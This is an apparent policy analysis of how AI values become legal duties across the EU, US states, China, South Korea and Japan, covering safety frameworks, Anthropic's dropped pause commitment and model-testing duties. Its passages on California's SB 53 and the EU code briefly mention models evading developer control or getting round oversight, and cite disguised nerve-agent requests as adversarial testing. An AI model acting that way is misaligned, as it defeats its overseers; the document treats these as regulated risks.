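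The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, implements this through a contract clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles". Officers must insert the clause into covered contracts with immediate effect. It governs how the contractor designs, configures, operates and maintains its AI systems, and the contractor must pass it on to subcontractors at every level. Officers should add it to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest when they use an option to extend. The department also requires tests for accuracy, bias, security weaknesses and robustness before a system goes into operation.

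This clause passes all six parts of the test. The contractor has to act, the contract triggers the duty, and documents and test results supply the proof. The contracting officer can check them and end the contract if the contractor won't fix a problem. A recommendation in a strategy became this clause in less than ten months, compared with six years in the EU.

The duty is narrower than it looks, though. "Truthful" and "neutral" are hard to test, and two competent officials could disagree about the same answer. Developers already produce much of the minimum paperwork for other customers. Vought's memorandum exempts national security systems, and the Energy Department has for now left out the contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories. The memorandum does not require a developer to change the version of a model that it sells to everyone else, and it expires in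 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

It is also a duty about political bias. Neither of the two principles covers the severe risks discussed in the plan, such as help with biological weapons. The government in office can use procurement to make almost any value it chooses enforceable against a willing seller.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan, by contrast, started with a statute, though one that is aspirational in much the same way as a strategy. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, aims to encourage the development and use of AI while dealing with its risks. It set up a national AI headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a national strategy, called the basic plan for AI, which the cabinet adopted that December. The act's most definite requirements therefore apply to the state.

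Companies have a general duty to cooperate, which officials can back with guidance, information requests and publicity but not with fines. If a developer's model repeatedly gave users dangerous instructions and the company ignored official advice to add safeguards, officials could penalise the company only under another law that covered its conduct, such as privacy, copyright or criminal law.

The approach may work better than its lack of penalties would suggest. Japanese companies have long followed informal guidance from ministries they will have to deal with again, and public criticism could drive away a company's customers. Officials can also use publicity quickly because it doesn't require a court case. These pressures are probably weaker for the frontier developers, most of which are American or Chinese and have less at stake in their relations with Japanese ministries. Unless they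 want Japanese business, they have little to lose by refusing to cooperate.

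## Which values have become duties in AI statutes

A few legislatures have turned some of the values in AI strategies into duties. Who must perform a duty matters as much as what it requires. Suppose a laboratory (the model developer) trains a general-purpose model, a software firm (the provider of the finished system) builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain (the user organisation, which EU law calls a deployer) uses the tool to decide whom to interview. If the tool marks down older applicants, the fault could lie with any of the three. A frontier developer that sells its own chatbot is both a model developer and a provider.

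### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and policing. A provider can avoid the label by documenting that a listed system does only a minor or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people. None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Under the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

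Most of these duties fall on the provider, the software firm in the example. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system against metrics it set in advance, and reduce the risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk, and for most of the listed uses the provider assesses its own compliance.

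The fairness duty is in the rules on data. Training and test data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The provider must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. This duty can conflict with privacy, because a firm can't easily check whether its tool marks down applicants of one ethnic origin without knowing the applicants' origins. The act therefore lets providers use such sensitive data if no other data would work, provided they secure it, don't share it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The July 2026 amendments extended this permission to developers of other systems and models, but added that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. The developer of a general-purpose model might still have to address very large-scale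 discrimination, because the act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights.

The act makes human oversight a duty for both provider and deployer. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". When a system identifies somebody remotely from a face or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The act doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes.

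To make providers accountable, the act requires them to write technical documentation before they sell the system and keep it for ten years. They must also set out in writing what managers and staff are responsible for. Providers that break their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and send the results to an authority. The act lists no fine for skipping this assessment, so any penalty has to come from national law.

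Model developers can avoid most of these duties. If an employer turns a general-purpose chatbot that was not sold for hiring into a tool for ranking applicants, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The company that made the chatbot must then supply documentation and technical access, and the July amendments added a fine for refusing. But the company is exempt from this duty to cooperate if it "has clearly specified" that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and one sentence in the terms of use may be enough. A developer that knowingly supplies a model for a high-risk product cannot use this exemption and must agree in writing on what information and help it will give.

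### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act regulates similar matters with fewer rules and much smaller penalties. Its stated purpose includes protecting "human rights and dignity", in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The chapter on ethics and trust opens with articles on ethical principles, private ethics committees, government policy and support for certification. The first article headed as an "obligation" is Article 31, in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation. As Jie reported, companies have duties concerning transparency, the safety of very large models, and "high-impact" AI.

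The transparency duty requires a company to tell users in advance that a product relies on generative or high-impact AI, and to label generative AI output. The safety duty applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

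Most of the Korean act's obligations concern high-impact AI, the counterpart of the EU's high-risk category, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). The category covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as energy, drinking water, health care, hiring, lending, transport and the assessment of school pupils. Companies must have plans for managing risks and protecting users, assign people to supervise the system, keep records, and explain its results as far as the technology allows. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system that is both high-impact and very large is subject to both sets of duties. The act requires only an effort to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. Unlike the EU's act, it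 bans no type of AI outright, Shin & Kim note.

These duties fall on companies that develop AI or use it to provide products and services. The supermarket in the example only buys a tool for its own hiring, so it is probably a "user" under the act and would have no duty to supervise the tool, unlike an EU deployer in the same position.

Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the only three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to give the advance notice, failing to appoint a local representative where the act requires one, and disobeying a corrective order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,400 according to TRT World's *South Korea enacts comprehensive law to govern safe use of AI models* (2026). A company that puts nobody in charge of a high-impact system, or a frontier developer that skips its risk assessment, can therefore be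 fined only after it ignores a ministry order to correct the breach.

The ministry is also generally deferring investigations and fines for at least the first year. The International Trade Administration lists an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* adds that the ministry chose not to use the enforcement decree to extend the list of high-impact areas. The "no bite" criticism is fair with respect to fines. The ministry's power to suspend a service is more serious for a company that wants Korean customers, although the fine for ignoring a suspension order is capped at the same 30 million won.

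### Fairness and oversight in China and the American states

China's strongest fairness duty applies earlier in development than the EU's, and it is already in force. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, companies that offer a service to the Chinese public must take "effective measures" (translated) against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation, health and other traits. They must do so when they design algorithms, choose training data, train the model and run the service. The Interim Measures don't define how much bias is too much, so officials have wide discretion.

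Sharma, Koysev and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of China in *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases*. They compared the EU, the United States and China on three cases: a robotic arm for rehabilitation, AI used to collect debts, and AI that allocates scarce computing power. For the robotic arm, they found mandatory fairness rules in the EU and China but only voluntary AI guidance in the United States. They compared legal texts, and their evidence on Chinese enforcement is second-hand.

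The clearest state-level fairness rule on AI in the United States binds organisations that use AI. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", whether or not the employer intends it. The ban also covers hiring. A Texas law that took effect the same day covers developers as well as deployers, but only if they intend to discriminate, which is hard to prove. Colorado passed a broader duty of "reasonable care" in 2024, but it never took effect. The state delayed the act, then replaced it in May 2026 with one that drops the duty.

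Human oversight duties outside the EU and South Korea are narrow. In California, AI used by a health insurer may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, because a licensed professional must make that decision. China's rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to provide for human intervention in what appears on front pages and trending lists, with the stated aim of promoting content in line with mainstream values.

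### Disclosing and marking AI content

Transparency to users is the value that legislators have most often turned into a working duty. Four EU duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) divide them between the companies that provide a system and those that use it:

- Providers of chatbots and similar systems must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
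- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a "machine-readable format", for example with metadata or an invisible watermark.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.
- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must inform the people exposed to them.

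Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The marks must be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible", and tools for standard editing, such as correcting grammar, are exempt. More than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies that don't sign must still mark their content and risk the same fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

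The marking duty applies to providers of AI systems, including general-purpose systems, not to model developers as such. A company that runs its own image generator must mark the images, but one that only publishes a model for others to download can leave the marking to whoever builds an application with it.

China's labelling rules came earlier and cover more of the steps between generating content and delivering it to an audience. Four agencies issued them in March 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, and they took effect that September. The rules require explicit labels that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in an audio clip. They also require implicit labels in the file's metadata that record the content's AI origin, the service that produced it, and a reference number.

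Platforms that distribute content must check for these labels. If the metadata show that a post is AI-generated, the platform must tell readers. If the metadata are missing but the uploader declares that the post is AI-generated, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated, and if the platform itself finds signs of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI-generated. Uploaders must declare AI content, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A service may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling the file, but the service must keep a record for at least six months. The rules contain no fines of their own and rely on penalties in other laws.

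The Chinese system may well work better for ordinary readers than the EU's, because the EU's AI Act doesn't require platforms to look for the marks. But the Chinese system also gives a government that censors content another way to trace where a post came from.

In the United States, California requires operators of companion chatbots to give "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and people harmed by a violation can sue. A separate California law on marking AI images, audio and video takes effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's rules. It applies to services with more than a million monthly users, which must also offer the public a free tool for detecting their content.

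### Privacy and accountability

AI statutes leave most of privacy to data protection law. The EU act's main addition is a ban on selling or using AI systems that build facial recognition databases through the "untargeted scraping of facial images" from the internet or security cameras. China's generative AI measures forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping identifiable records of users' prompts. From January 2027, rules written by California's privacy regulator will require businesses that use automated tools to make significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing to give notice and, in many cases, let people opt out. South Korea's AI act has no comparable duty and leaves privacy to the country's privacy statute.

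Legislators have mostly turned accountability into record-keeping, and these duties do reach model developers. Under the EU act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested each model and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. This duty took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. Chinese providers of generative AI are legally responsible for the content their services produce, and many must file details of their algorithms with the government. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

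### Dignity, inclusion and the environment

The EU AI Act protects human dignity through its strictest rules. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to cause significant harm, systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty in harmful ways, and social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. The act's introductory text explains the bans on manipulation and social scoring partly in terms of human dignity. Violating the bans can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the high-risk rules. South Korea's act mentions human dignity in its statement of purpose and its definition of "AI ethics", but neither requires a company to do anything.

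Bans also took effect on 2 December 2026 on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these bans if its system was made for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The bans therefore apply to general image generators, including those run by frontier developers.

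Other jurisdictions protect dignity more narrowly. In China, services that edit faces or voices must prompt users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. Texas bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or self-harm.

Few statutory duties concern inclusion. From December 2027, the EU act will require providers to make high-risk systems accessible to people with disabilities, in line with existing accessibility laws. The only related duty in the act that already applies is that notices about AI must meet the applicable accessibility requirements. The act leaves diverse development teams and wider participation in design to voluntary codes. In its notice on South Korea's draft decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) told companies to take users' age and physical condition into account when labelling AI. China's rules require recommendation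 platforms to adapt their services to older people but leave any penalties to other laws.

Environmental sustainability carries one small duty, which applies to model developers in the EU. Their technical documentation must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", which they can estimate from the computing power used. They must give the documentation to officials on request but don't have to publish it, and the EU AI Act sets no limit on energy use. By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether binding measures are needed.

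### What Italy and Vietnam add

Italy's AI law, in force since October 2025, mostly supplements the EU act, but it places some stricter duties on individuals. Judges must make judicial decisions themselves, and lawyers and other professionals must tell clients when they use AI. Everyone also has a duty to respect dignity, since spreading AI-made fakes of a person without consent, and so causing unjust harm, is now a crime punishable by one to five years in prison.

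Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Its duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, resemble those in the EU act but apply to new systems 21 months earlier. Existing systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance. The law covers no values beyond those in the EU act, and its reach depends largely on which systems the government lists as high-risk.

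### The values side by side

In the table, "words only" means that the statute states the value as a principle, encourages it, requires only an effort towards it, or doesn't mention it. A narrow duty covers only one sector or practice.

| Value | EU | South Korea | China | US states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Not yet in force: providers | Words only | In force: providers, including when they train models | In force: Illinois employers; Texas developers and deployers, if they intend to discriminate |
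| Human oversight | Not yet in force: providers and deployers | In force: providers of high-impact AI | In force, narrow: recommendation platforms | In force, narrow: California health insurers |
| Privacy | In force, narrow: anyone scraping faces | Words only | In force: providers | Not yet in force: California businesses using automated decisions |
| Transparency to users | In force: providers and deployers | In force: providers | In force: providers, platforms and uploaders | In force: California providers |
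| Accountability | In force: model developers; not yet in force: high-risk providers | In force: providers of high-impact AI and developers of very large models | In force: providers | In force: frontier developers |
| Human dignity | In force: providers and deployers | Words only | In force, narrow: face and voice editing | In force, narrow: Texas developers and deployers |
| Inclusion | Not yet in force, except for AI notices | In force, narrow: AI labels | In force, narrow: recommendation platforms | Words only |
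| Environment | In force, narrow: model developers | Words only | Words only | Words only |

Who must comply depends on the value and, for fairness, on the jurisdiction. In Illinois, fairness duties bind organisations that use AI. In the EU, the heavier fairness duty will fall on the provider of the finished system, and in China the duty extends to training. Frontier laws place safety duties on model developers. Duties to disclose information to users mostly bind providers, so they reach frontier developers because those companies also run chatbots. Dignity carries binding duties at least in Europe, but inclusion binds almost no one.

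The duties in force all concern things an official can check, such as whether a label is present, whether a company has a file, or whether a banned product is on sale. Fairness and inclusion are harder to check this way, which probably helps explain why the EU's fairness duty amounts to examining data and its inclusion duty uses existing accessibility standards.

### Whether general law already does the job

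Governments also enforce these values through laws that are not specific to AI. Discrimination law applies to an employer whether a manager or a computer rejects the applicant. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an American federal case over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A federal court in California has since let a similar age claim proceed against Workday, which supplies screening software to employers, so general law can apply to software suppliers too. In Europe, privacy law provides a form of human oversight by limiting automated decisions. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that these limits can cover a credit score itself if a lender relies heavily on it.

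The argument is strongest for privacy, because general privacy statutes are stricter and more detailed than the AI laws and apply directly to the personal data developers collect for training. It also has force for dignity. In January 2026, nearly a year before the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes took effect, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, a general law on online platforms, over such images made with X's Grok tool.

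The argument is weaker for fairness. A rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her, let alone how it ranked others, and general discrimination law usually doesn't require anyone to test the software first. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about debt collection in the United States, where lending and collection laws hold companies to account afterwards but set few requirements for the AI beforehand. Enforcement also depends on who is in office. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects without proof of intent, which are the cases most likely to expose a biased model.

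General law does the least to address the severe risks of frontier models. Discrimination, privacy and consumer statutes don't require developers to check before releasing a model whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

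## Duties to publish and follow a safety framework

Laws written for frontier AI deal with severe risks mainly by requiring each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Anthropic published the first version of its own in September 2023, before any of these laws existed, and such frameworks later became a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's rules, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The laws add a penalty for a company that doesn't follow its framework.

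### What California's SB 53 requires

The main duty falls on large frontier developers. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased decisions and small frauds, even if there are a million such frauds.

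The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
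5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets round its oversight

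The word "approaches" gives companies wide discretion. For example, a developer must describe its approach to third-party assessment, but the act doesn't require it to hire a third party. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and calls for developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The Governor of California (2025) used firmer wording than the statute when announcing the law, describing a framework that shows how a company "has incorporated" recognised standards.

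Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases each new model. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. They can include all this in the system card they already publish with most models. Since the report can appear at the same time as the model, outsiders get no chance to object before release. Developers do not have to publish a report for models they use only internally.

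For internal use, large developers instead send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal for submitting the summaries confidentially, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. The duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so how much the state learns depends largely on how often the company's own framework calls for one.

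Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and can change them at any time without anyone's approval. They have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so a company can loosen a rule up to a month before explaining why. The act sets no standard for a good justification.

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. A statement outside the framework, such as in a blog post or interview, could break these rules, but a reasonable statement made in good faith does not. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns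 permit, and keep the full text for five years.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large developer that publishes no compliant framework, makes a false statement or fails to follow its own framework. The duty therefore meets all six parts of the test for an operational obligation, even though the developer writes much of what it must follow.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois use the same ten headings, 30-day rule and ban on false statements. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act to match after Governor Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

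The rewritten act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is still somewhat stricter. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, which should make a vague framework harder to defend. A developer needs agreement from a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services before changing the three-monthly schedule for its internal-use summaries. The office can also write rules to implement the act, and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could probably use these powers to make developers say more about their thresholds, but the powers don't clearly allow it to set the thresholds itself.

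Illinois keeps California's softer verb, "approaches", but developers there will have to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make models easier to compare. Illinois is also the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's framework and reporting duties, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

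### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, but it doesn't require them to write a framework. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks for a "state-of-the-art" framework and covers much more than the American headings.

A signatory must divide each risk on the code's fixed list into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The listed risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In its framework, the signatory must describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when it will build a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must also justify why these tiers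 keep the risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case tests understate a model's abilities or users find a way round the safeguards.

Under the code, signatories will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. None of the three state laws contains such a rule.

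The AI Office also receives more information than American officials do. Within five business days of confirming a framework or an update, a signatory must give the office unredacted access to it, along with a log of what changed and why. Before releasing a model, the signatory must send the office a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The public receives less, since signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

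| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, which must justify them to the AI Office |
| Must the developer stop if the risk is too high? | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so | Yes, but it defines "too high" |
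| After a material change | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Give the AI Office the new text and reasons within five business days |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer can choose | The state must agree to any change | The state must agree to any change | No separate summaries; the framework and model report cover internal use |

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code in August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the code, arguing that it restricts innovation. Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, are not on the list either. Readers can infer little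 about the safety chapter from the number of signatures, because its chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

Companies that don't sign the code must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta would have to show the AI Office that its own methods adequately assess and mitigate the systemic risks of any covered model. The Commission's guidelines suggest doing this by comparing those methods with the code's measures, so the AI Office is likely to judge companies against the code even if they rejected it. Signing mainly reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to models and order recalls, whether or not a company has signed.

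### The developer chooses its own thresholds

The state laws specify what topics a framework must cover but let the company decide what to say about them. Suppose one developer sets its biological threshold at a model that gives significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree, and promises not to release such a model without strong safeguards. A second developer sets its threshold at a model that can design and produce a new pathogen with no human help, and promises to "consider further measures" when a model reaches it. Both have defined a threshold and described a response, so both could comply with California's law. If each then released a model that significantly helped such a person make a known pathogen, without adding safeguards, only the first developer would have broken its framework.

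A duty to follow a published framework gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment creates a risk of penalties that a vague one doesn't. Companies may still avoid a visibly weak framework because it could embarrass them and put off customers or future employees, but that pressure existed before the law.

The EU's code is less vulnerable to this problem because the AI Office can question a company's reasons for calling a risk acceptable. The second developer would struggle to justify its threshold as state of the art. But the company still makes the first judgement, and officials who disagree would have to show that this judgement was inadequate by using tests that experts dispute.

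### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause training, the best-known commitment in any developer's framework. Early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels, each with matching safeguards. If the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer).

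Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps the stricter measures as industry-wide recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic made some commitments conditional on competitors doing the same, and promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

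Under California's law, the state could not have made Anthropic keep the pause commitment, but Anthropic may have had to publish and justify its removal, depending on which document contained it. Anthropic had published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025. Under version 3.0, its policy is voluntary and leaves the statute's requirements to "separate compliance frameworks". If the commitment was only in the voluntary policy, the 30-day rule didn't apply to its removal. If the SB 53 framework contained or incorporated it, Anthropic had to publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. The attorney general might also argue that the policy was itself a framework, because the act defines frameworks by their content. The same requirement would then apply, but Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons on the day the change took effect anyway.

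Anthropic would have breached the law if it had put the pause in its SB 53 framework, reached the trigger and carried on training. But it could have avoided the breach by amending the framework first, and it says the situation that worried it had not yet arisen. The ban on false statements would also have stopped it from dropping the commitment while still telling the public that it would pause. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that when Anthropic released its SB 53 framework, it said that under the law, companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That wording does not rule out abandoning them openly.

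Neither of the other state laws was in force. New York's would have required Anthropic to publish and justify the change in the same way, and its requirement for detail might have made Anthropic explain more fully what replaced the pause. Under Illinois's law, an auditor could have checked whether Anthropic followed the old framework while it was in effect and announced the change properly, but would have had no authority over whether Anthropic kept the pause.

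The EU result is different, because Anthropic signed the code. The commitment it dropped was to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. The code's rule on when developers may proceed is similar, with no exception for those whose rivals carry on. So Anthropic still has something like that duty for models covered by the EU's rules. It would also have had to tell the AI Office how and why any related part of its EU framework had changed. But Anthropic decides what counts as acceptable, the AI Office had no enforcement powers until that August, and a company could presumably leave the code and try to show compliance another way.

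### The case for disclosure first

The best argument for leaving thresholds to companies is that governments don't yet know where to set them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by having the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own methods and disclose the evidence behind them. The disclosures are meant to let officials check the companies' claims and help legislators write better rules later. The report calls the law a first step that should not be "the final chapter".

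Some of the writers have ties to SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group whose recommendations the law follows and now works at Anthropic, and another writer has since joined the state office that receives the reports. Still, Anthropic's experience supports the argument. After more than two years of using fixed capability levels, the company wrote in version 3.0 that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. If a legislature had copied the 2023 levels into a statute, it would now be enforcing a scheme that the company that invented it has largely abandoned.

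Disclosure can also expose what a company would prefer to hide. The California committee's analysis repeats the working group's comparison with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. A developer that must summarise its risk assessments, and can't lawfully mislead the public about them, will find it harder to conceal the risks it knows about.

But a company can comply fully with a weak framework and produce weak evidence as a result. If it sets its threshold so high that no current model comes near it, its assessments may reveal little about dangers below that level. Frameworks with different thresholds are also hard to compare. Some of the most useful evidence, on models that companies use internally before release, goes to a few officials in confidence, but SB 53 gives those officials no power to reject a framework or demand a better test. The Carnegie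 report itself says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

Not knowing where to set thresholds is a good reason to keep numbers out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to give nobody the authority to tell a company that its framework is inadequate. The EU's code lets developers set the thresholds but makes them defend their choices to a regulator. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework recommends a similar arrangement for the whole industry, in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

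## Duties to test models

The thresholds in a safety framework describe what a model can do, so a developer can apply them only if it tests the model. Laws on testing can impose four different duties:

- A duty to run tests means that the developer must test its model, whatever the results.
- A duty to report tests means that it must disclose which tests it ran, even if there were very few.
- A duty to pass means that it must hold a model back until the results are good enough.
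- A duty to let the state test means that it must give officials access to the model.

A developer could fulfil a duty to test a model even if the model failed every test. Most jurisdictions combine some testing duties and leave out others.

| Jurisdiction | Run tests | Report tests | Pass | Let the state test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes, to the AI Office | Partly: under the Code of Practice, by criteria the developer sets | Yes, since August 2026 |
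| China | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion | Yes, when filing | Yes, with numerical pass marks | Yes: providers must cooperate with inspections |
| South Korea | Partly: developers must assess risks | Yes, to the ministry | No | No specific duty |
| California, New York and Illinois | Only the tests that the developer's framework promises | Yes, in summaries | Only if the framework says so | No |
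| US federal government and UK | No | No | No | Voluntary |

### What the EU requires

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation" with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behaviour, for instance by disguising a request for a nerve agent recipe as chemistry homework. The article doesn't specify how many tests to run, when to run them, who should run them, or what result should keep a model off the market. A developer can settle these questions by following the Code of Practice or, once one exists, a European standard.

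The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies most of the missing detail. Signatories run light, often automated tests throughout development, at points they choose, such as when training compute reaches a given amount. They must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. For their most capable models, they must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or one of two other exceptions applies.

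A signatory must give the AI Office its report by the time it releases the model. The office can allow another 15 business days if the signatory is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version, so officials may not see the full results until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

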